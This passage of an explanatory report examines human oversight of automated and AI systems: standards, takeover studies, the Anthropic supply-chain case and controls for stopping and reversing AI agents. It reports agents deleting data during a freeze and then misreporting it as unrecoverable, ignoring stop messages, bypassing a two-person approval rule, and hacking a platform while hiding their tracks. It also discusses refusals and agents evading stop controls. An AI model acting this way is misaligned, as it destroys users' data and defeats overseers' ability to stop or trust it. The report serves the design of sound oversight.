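The standard requires two-person approval only at its highest security level, for actions with serious consequences. It advises against two-person approval where somebody must act immediately, as in an emergency shutdown. At the upper levels, a supervisor must also be able to override a user's permissions for a limited time. If an attack makes normal operation impossible, the system must be able to set its outputs to a state that its designers chose in advance.

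An account that never locks gives an attacker unlimited guesses, so it needs some other protection. A plant can restrict the account to one console in a guarded control room, so that an attacker would have to get into the room before guessing passwords. A red stop button on a factory wall also relies on restricted physical access. This protection is less suitable for a delivery robot, since anyone on the pavement can reach the button, though the harm is small if they can only stop the robot.

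Organisations set up "break-glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, for cases that nobody foresaw. They prepare an emergency account with wide powers and keep its password in a sealed envelope or its card in a locked box. Using the account alerts others, and the access expires after perhaps an hour. Afterwards somebody reviews what the user did and replaces the password. US health privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching patient records in an emergency.

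Exceptional access, meant for emergencies, becomes a security risk when staff use it routinely. When Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied a month of access logs from Norwegian hospitals in 2006, they found that staff had used exceptional access for more than half of the patients' records. At that rate nobody can review every use, and an intruder's use looks like any other. The remedy is probably to widen ordinary permissions until exceptional access is rare again.

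### What security assessors check

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, requires AI systems to be designed so that human operators can evaluate a model's outputs before relying on them and intervene in actions that the model starts, such as sending emails or changing records. The requirement applies in every HITRUST assessment that covers the security of AI systems.

Assessors look at five things:

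| Level | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Policy | A policy, written or not, that covers both abilities |
| Procedure | Instructions for carrying them out |
| Implemented | Both abilities in the actual application, checked on a sample where possible |
| Measured | Measurements of how well they work |
| Managed | A process for dealing with the problems found |

HITRUST's suggested test for the third level is to review the application and confirm that operators can evaluate outputs and intervene, which does little more than repeat the requirement. The test sets no time limit and doesn't check that only the right people can intervene. Suppose an email assistant has a "cancel" button that works for ten seconds after it sends a message. An assessor might well accept it, although an employee who reads her notifications once an hour would almost never press it in time. A stricter assessor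 could ask what share of unwanted messages staff cancelled.

HITRUST files its requirement for human intervention under logging and monitoring, and relates it to published lists of threats to language models. These threats include prompt injection and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. Intervention is therefore also a defence against attackers, because a person can stop an assistant that a malicious web page has manipulated.

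The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025, first as the specification TS 104 223 and then as the European Standard EN 304 223. The standard recommends that developers and operators build in capabilities for human oversight ("should"). Where they rely on oversight to control a risk, it requires them to design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work ("shall"). A bank whose risk assessment relies on staff to catch a model's mistakes must therefore give them the means to do so. Operators must also log what the system and its users do.

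Government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The agencies want people to stay involved in important decisions, and they want plants designed so that the failure of an AI component doesn't disrupt them. They consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to an AI system without giving that system a standing connection back in. Neither the AI nor an attacker who takes it over can then operate the pumps directly, so an engineer has to make any changes the AI recommends.

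### Who can stop a bus in Oslo

Anyone who can intervene in a system can also disrupt it, and the people who depend on the system may see that power as a threat. In 2025, the Oslo region's public transport company examined the electronics of two electric buses, one made by the Chinese company Yutong and the other by the Dutch company VDL, inside a disused mine that blocked outside signals. Both buses had human drivers, so this was not a test of AI, but a driverless bus could have the same kind of connection.

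Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The manufacturer could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop a bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

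Yutong disputed this. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. An approval rule protects the operator only if the bus enforces it, for instance by rejecting any update without the operator's own signature. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on Yutong to ask first.

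Some of the disagreement was about wording. The Danish transport company Movia told Fortune (2025) that, according to the Norwegian findings, neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Ruter agreed that nobody could drive it remotely. But stopping a bus requires much less control than driving it, and a stop in a tunnel can be dangerous. Movia added that the problem affects all vehicles with such electronics, wherever they come from. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Movia had decided to tighten its own security.

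Removing the connection also makes repairs slower. If VDL found a dangerous software fault, a mechanic would have to visit every bus, whereas Yutong could correct its buses overnight. About 110,000 Yutong buses operate in 130 countries and regions, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. Anyone who stole a single key could use the same connection to do damage on that scale. A transport company can keep most of the benefit of remote updates by holding its own key, so that no update takes effect until its engineers have tested and signed it.

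### Anthropic's influence over its models

In the United States, a similar worry about a supplier led to two court cases with opposite results. Defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, then asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

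The U.S. Department of War's original argument was about intervention. An official's memo warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined this claim in detail in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the department's systems. Anthropic also cannot see what users ask.

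| Route | What Anthropic can do | What the department can do |
|---|---|---|
| Live access | Nothing, once the model is in place | Keep it that way |
| A new version | Train it differently | Test it before approving it |
| Trained-in limits | Make the model refuse some tasks | Test for refusals, or choose another supplier |
| Contract terms | Forbid uses, without technical means of enforcement | Negotiate, or choose another supplier |

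The government changed its argument during the case. On 17 March, the official who had written the memo declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, in his next declaration, he discussed only updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that the department's true concern was that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version, not that it had live access.

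A poisoned version is possible in principle, and testing might not reveal it, because a saboteur could choose a trigger that no tester would think of. But this is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. The government's remaining reason was a lack of trust, based largely on Anthropic's public criticism. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. She also held that it did not fit the law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract.

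On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

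The California record makes both incidents look less serious. It describes refusals at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, a problem Anthropic helped to resolve. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but nobody identified any step to stop it, and the company's chief executive told the department that Anthropic had no objection. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the appeals court's majority considered Anthropic's conduct rather than its motives. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was about hostile acts carried out by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that ordinary licence terms could now make a supplier a security risk.

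AFPI, a policy group that supported the government in the appeal, objects to a supplier's "private veto over lawful operations". This objection has some force when a buyer cannot replace the supplier quickly, because a refusal mid-operation would then amount to an outside stop command. It is weaker here because the department knew the contract limits in advance and could buy elsewhere. Anthropic also has no live connection of the kind that concerned Ruter in the bus case. A limit trained into a model before delivery is not an intervention in ISO/IEC's sense, since nobody acts on the running system.

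The rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because the two laws define the risk differently. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

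## Whether people intervene in time

A stop command can be quick, reliable and well protected, but it won't prevent harm if nobody gives it in time. The person in charge is part of the system, and evaluators can measure that person's performance. Suppose a control-room operator notices 90% of dangerous faults, makes the right decision about 80% of those, and acts on 90% of those decisions in time. She prevents harm in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of cases, even if the stop button never fails. Real figures vary a lot with the task.

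### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot in both directions. Something is usually wrong with the process when an operator has to take over, so she needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone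 who has to step in suddenly can't.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Experiments from around 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to intervene in them.

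*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating people mainly as a source of error. It argues that variation in how people work is indispensable, and that few of the usual remedies, such as training and written procedures, would work without it. Bainbridge partly anticipated this, and found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack.

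### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have tested takeovers most thoroughly in cars. Takeover time usually runs from the car's request to take over, or the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

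The table shows how much various conditions changed the average time when researchers compared them within the same study. The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning period | +1.35 s |
| Device in the driver's hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
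| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

Drivers seem to take over more slowly when warned earlier, partly because they have more time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites earlier meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning lengthened takeover time by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. If a carmaker extended the warning from 5 to 10 seconds, drivers would take over 1 to 1.5 seconds later and still have at least 3.5 seconds more to deal with the hazard.

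Some drivers take much longer than average to take over from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over in non-emergency situations after they had been reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. A system designed for the average driver therefore gives slow drivers too little time, and the shortfall is largest in the conditions that slow everyone down.

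*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that takeover time alone is a poor measure of safety, because drivers may first move the wheel before they understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning periods of 5 to 15 seconds, which left drivers an average of about 6 seconds after their first response. Drivers may also ignore warnings that come too early because they take them for false alarms.

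### The ten-second rule

Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, as reproduced by MarkLines, the car keeps driving after it signals the driver to take over, and it must escalate its warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still has not responded, the car begins to stop by itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first signal. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

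Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, but less than half the longest time that Eriksson and Stanton recorded. For an event that the car can foresee, such as the end of the stretch where it may drive itself, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. The regulation aims for braking of no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the shortest such distance is:

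36.1 × 10 + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 metres

This takes about 19 seconds, so a driver who needed 25.7 seconds would find the car already stopped. The rule therefore does not depend on every driver responding in time, but it does not guarantee ten seconds of clear road. The car can issue the request for an unexpected event only once it detects that event, and it has to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

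UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved a broader regulation on automated driving. According to the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July.

### Whether reviewers correct wrong advice

People who review single decisions often have more time than a driver, but they still miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that was not there, but only 40% where it overlooked something.

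Whether such reviewers improve the result depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers with the experts' rates reverse every output they disagree with.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that stand | 100 | 56 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers reverse | 0 | 90 |
| Total errors | 100 | 146 |

Review reduces the total only if the AI's error rate w satisfies

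0.44w > 0.10(1 − w), which means w > 18.5%

If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly reversed output, review is worthwhile when the AI system's error rate is above about 2.2%. A more accurate system can therefore make the same reviewers less useful, even if their performance doesn't change.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they were no more willing to follow correct advice. Their training may explain the lower rate, though cadets differ from the public in other ways too.

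Task design also affects whether people catch AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, some participants had to correct each AI error they flagged. This made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did, and sceptical participants caught more errors.

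False alarms also encourage over-reliance. In the earlier example of a detector for unfamiliar inputs, only about 4% of alarms were real, so an operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about 96% of the time. Operators who learn from experience to dismiss alarms will miss the real ones, even if they aren't obviously careless.

### How people supervise AI agents

AI coding agents produce a similar stream of warnings when they ask permission for each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone does not show that people approve them without reading.

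An experiment in the same announcement is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request per session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six commands that the check had missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

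Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about attention.

Experienced users tend to stop approving each action and instead step in when something looks wrong. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an early 2026 Anthropic study, about 20% of new users' sessions ran with automatic approval of every action, compared with over 40% among people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that manual approval was the default setting, so some users may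 have changed it to suit a preference they already had.

More interruptions could mean closer supervision, but the study doesn't show how often people failed to interrupt when they should have, or how often they interrupted too late. Even someone who is watching can be too late, because an agent can delete a folder before a person finishes reading the command.

People can contribute more when they check something that the agents do not. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments run by a person and several AI agents. A lead agent introduced about half of all the errors and caught many of its own. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the other agents' errors. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, but the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure. This led the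 agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a faulty trading program that its staff did not stop in time. The program was conventional software, not a trained model, but the staff faced the same problem as anyone supervising a fast automated system. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the sequence of events.

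| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a trading function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that tells Power Peg when it has filled an order, and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers and misses the eighth; nobody checks the work |
| 1 August, 8:01 | Knight's system begins e-mailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled"; 97 such messages go out before the market opens |
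| 9:30 | The market opens, and customers' orders activate Power Peg on the eighth server, which keeps buying and selling without counting; senior staff see a large position building up |
| The next 45 minutes | Technical staff look for the fault while the system goes on trading; they remove the new code from the seven working servers, which activates Power Peg there too |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

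In those 45 minutes, the system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

Several warnings reached people without prompting the right action. Staff generally did not read the e-mails, which Knight had not designed as alerts. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. The main monitoring display did not show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

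Most of the delay came after staff had noticed the problem. Senior staff saw the position at the opening, but the technical team tried to repair the program while it was still connected to the market. The SEC found that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Some hesitation is understandable, because disconnecting would have interrupted customers' orders. A rule agreed beforehand could have spared them the decision, for instance by requiring them to disconnect whenever an account exceeded its limit and nobody could explain why within a minute.

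An automatic limit would have been even faster. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies, but not for this program. Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a process whose failure would be unacceptable if such a response is impossible. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

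### False assurance and blame

Some critics conclude that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In 2022, Ben Green, a scholar of law and technology, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect. As a result, Green argued, the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to justify using flawed algorithms. The AI Act's oversight duties are open to a similar objection because they set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

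Oversight can also shift blame to the operator. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". An operator with little real control may absorb the blame for a failure and protect the company that built the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had relied on the driver to react.

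The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* says, on behalf of motoring clubs, that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. This protects a driver who reasonably relies on the car, but it does not settle who is responsible in the seconds after the car signals the driver to take over.

The criticism applies best to people who have to spot rare errors in a long stream of correct outputs, such as the testers who approved dangerous commands. It is weaker where reviewers have time and their own information, as the scientist in the X-ray experiments did. Green proposes that agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. This would require measuring the people as well as the software.

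### What improves the results

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many of these people had poor tools and little practice, and some of the measurements support them. In the takeover studies, drivers responded a second faster in their second takeover, and 1.41 seconds faster when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it appeared only on a display. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 50 metres in 1.41 seconds. But the second takeover came within the same experiment, so the improvement does not show whether an annual drill would maintain a driver's skills.

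More time helps up to a point. Liang and colleagues cite a study that left drivers 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds between their first response and the hazard, and found that four seconds was the shortest time that kept collisions within the researchers' limit. They suggest that a car should estimate how long its driver will need, for instance from a camera that tracks where the driver is looking, and add a margin. This could help drivers who respond slowly without warning everyone else so early that they ignore it.

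Better information can make reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. The tool cites evidence from the court file for each legal requirement. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time per requirement fell by over 25%. Errors on the requirement about the balance of the debt fell by 62%. The people in this test were checking documents with AI help, which is easier than catching an AI system's mistakes without help.

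People may also pay more attention when they are asked fewer, more important questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections will be users changing their minds rather than correcting errors. Fewer requests alone would not be enough, because the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

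Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. An organisation can find out whether such measures work by planting known errors among the cases its reviewers see, as in the teaching-video study. If reviewers catch 44 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 34% and 54%. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep people alert, since operators would stop trusting it. A hundred planted errors among 10,000 ordinary cases would probably be few enough to avoid this, provided someone removes them before they affect a real decision.

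## Intervening in AI agents

Knight Capital's staff had to stop one program on eight servers that their company owned. An AI agent can be harder to stop, because it may work for hours using many tools, and its actions can take effect in email accounts, payment services and databases that belong to other organisations.

Suppose a travel agency asks an agent to rebook 300 customers after an airline strike. An hour later, the agent has started four copies of itself to share the work, paid for 40 hotel rooms and queued 60 cancellations for midnight. An employee notices that the rooms are for the wrong week. If she closes the window where she gave the task, the main process may end, but the copies may keep running, the cancellations will still go out at midnight, and the hotels already have the money.

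The person intervening also has trouble finding out what the agent is doing. A controllable system has to show its state, which for an agent includes every copy, unfinished command, queued job and open login. Hardly any of this appears in a chat window. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute, because it comes from the same model that made the mistake. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent then reported that the data was unrecoverable, but the founder restored it.

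The Replit case is one of 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted into 12 kinds of failure in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. All 12 occurred both when users took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone. With more autonomy, the failures took different forms. Some harmed people who had never used the agent, and some could not be undone. The researchers conclude that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model.

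The incidents come from two public databases that draw on press reports, so they do not show how often agents fail. The collection also includes conversations with chatbots. In a sample of the records that the search left out, 8% belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents.

### Message stops and enforced stops

A user can try to stop an agent by typing "stop" or by using a control that makes the surrounding software block or end the agent's work. The model has to interpret the typed message like any other input, so the message is only as reliable as the model is robust. The control works however the model interprets the situation, provided that the agent cannot alter the control.

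A message telling an agent to stop may not work in time, because many agents read new messages only between steps. If the current step is a command that deletes 10,000 files, the model may not read the message until all of them are gone. The model may also misjudge the message, for example by stopping one part of the task and continuing with another.

Tests can overstate how reliably users can stop an agent by sending it a message. Suppose an agent obeys 995 of 1,000 stop messages in a test where it is otherwise working normally. Users mostly need to stop an agent when it has already misunderstood something, and whatever caused the misunderstanding may also affect how it handles the stop message. The agent may therefore obey less often in those cases than the 99.5% measured in the test.

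In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks on websites, such as online shops, and sent a message partway through each task that added a requirement. The messages did not ask the agent to stop, so the results are only indirect evidence about stopping. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 tasks correctly (55%), and Mistral Large 3 completed 36 (22%). The models would probably have failed some of the tasks anyway, and newer models may do better. Even so, a person who corrects an agent by message cannot assume that the correction will work.

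### The email agent that kept deleting

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, described a failed attempt to stop an AI agent by message on 23 February 2026. Yue had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This worked for weeks on a test inbox where little was at stake. When she connected the agent to her larger main inbox, it began deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended the process.

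The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a task exceeds that limit, the software replaces older text with a summary, and here the summary evidently left out her instruction. The test inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction, in which case weeks of success on it could not have revealed the problem.

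TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the database records only an attempt to delete emails. All the accounts rest on Yue's own posts. It is also unclear whether the model ignored the stop messages or the software held them back while the agent was busy. An enforced stop that Yue could trigger from her phone would have worked in either case.

IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again. That promise offers little protection, because another compaction could remove it too.

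### The controls outside the model

Yue was later one of more than 100 people from 13 countries who contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety that followed a conference in May. It includes ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, interruptibility, means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so.

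The Consensus makes the agent's developers responsible for building the overrides, which must work outside the agent's reasoning. For example, the agent can send its actions through a gateway, which is ordinary code that checks each action before passing it on. When the operator presses "stop", the gateway blocks all further actions. The gateway must also check that the stop command comes from an authorised person.

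This arrangement fails if the agent can get around the gateway or change its settings. In 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access rights, not the AI. On either account, the agent had more access than it needed, and an agent with that much access might be able to switch off its own stop control.

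Developers should also provide steps between doing nothing and shutting everything down. The table shows four, in order of severity.

| Step | What the surrounding system does | What may continue | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Limits the number of actions per minute | All the work, at a lower rate | The agent is deleting more than usual |
| Pause | Accepts no new actions but keeps the agent's progress | Commands already sent | The operator is unsure and wants to look |
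| Isolate | Cuts the agent off from sensitive data and systems | Work that does not need them | The agent may have followed an instruction hidden in a web page |
| Terminate | Ends the agent, its copies and its queued jobs | Effects in other systems | The operator has confirmed serious harm |

The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, decides what should trigger each step. A bank might pause an agent after one unexpected payment, while a library might only slow down an agent that mislabels some books. The operator can also redirect an agent without ending the task. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes six ways to interrupt an agent, including changing an action before it takes effect and narrowing what the agent may do. One interruption can follow another. For example, the software might refer a doubtful action to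 a person, who then allows a smaller version of it.

### Withdrawing access

Ending the agent's main process does not take away its access. Copies and queued jobs may hold their own passwords or access tokens (digital passes that let a program use a service), so the operator has to cancel these too. This is much easier if the agent has its own account, because cancelling an account it shares with an engineer would also lock out the engineer.

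Some tokens remain valid until they expire, because the service that receives them does not check whether they have been cancelled. If tokens last a day, a forgotten copy of the agent may keep working for up to a day. Shortening their lifetime to 15 minutes ends its access within that time, but the system then has to issue new tokens all day.

Work already under way can also cause trouble after an interruption. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a server that revokes the old run's permission to affect anything and lets a new run take over whatever is still valid. If a user changes her mind while a coding agent is working, the server can keep what the agent has read from her files, which is still useful, but it must discard any undelivered output from the old plan. One way to do this is to number the runs. Once run 8 has replaced run 7, the gateway rejects everything numbered 7,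 however late it arrives.

A developer can also stop an agent that runs on its servers by refusing to run the model. This may be the quickest way to stop several hundred agents at once. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks. He called it "a warning shot". A developer does not have this control over a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

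### Reversing the effects

Stopping an agent prevents further harm but does not undo what the agent has already done. To reverse an agent's work, the software returns the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. It then carries out a compensating action, where one exists, for each effect outside the agent, such as cancelling a hotel booking the agent made. If an effect cannot be reversed, as with an email a customer has already read, the compensating action might be a second email with an apology.

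Restoring only a checkpoint can cause new errors. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that a checkpoint does not generally restore mailboxes, payment systems or remote databases, so the recovered system may combine states from different moments. If the travel agency restores its agent to a checkpoint from before the hotel payments, the agent has no record of them and may pay for the rooms again. The agency has to compare the checkpoint with its bank records before it restarts the agent.

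Under the Singapore Consensus, whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. That may be the deployer, the platform provider, or both. An agency that rents its agent from a cloud company should therefore settle in the contract who keeps the checkpoints and who cancels the bookings. Hotels may still refuse a refund, since neither party controls them.

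### An agent in a customer database

A mail-order company, for example, could combine these measures when using an agent to merge duplicate customer records. Each merge moves the orders to one record and hides the other. The agent may make up to 100 merges a minute, but it needs a person's approval to permanently delete the hidden records.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The database saves a snapshot, a complete copy that the agent cannot change, and the agent starts |
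| 14:20 | The agent asks for permission to delete the first 2,000 hidden records; an employee checks 20 and finds that it has merged a father with his son of the same name |
| 14:22 | She refuses and presses "pause"; the gateway blocks new merges, and the database completes or cancels the one in progress |
| 14:23 | She withdraws the agent's access, so 500 queued merges fail, and ends its processes |
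| 15:00 | Staff finish checking the log and find that 66 of the 2,200 merges were wrong |

The approval step caught the problem while the company could still reverse it, partly by luck. If 3% of merges are wrong, a random sample of 20 contains at least one error only 46% of the time (1 − 0.97^20), compared with 95% for a sample of 100.

The speed limit also helped. At 5,000 merges a minute, the agent would have made 110,000 by 14:22, about 3,300 of them wrong.

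To repair the damage, it is better to load the snapshot into a separate database and use it to correct only the affected customers' records than to restore the whole database. A full restore would undo the 66 wrong merges, but also the 2,134 correct ones and every order placed since 14:00. With the partial repair, staff only have to re-enter orders that the affected customers have placed since then. If a parcel has already left for the father's address instead of the son's, restoring the data won't correct the delivery, and someone has to ring the courier.

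### What developers provide and promise

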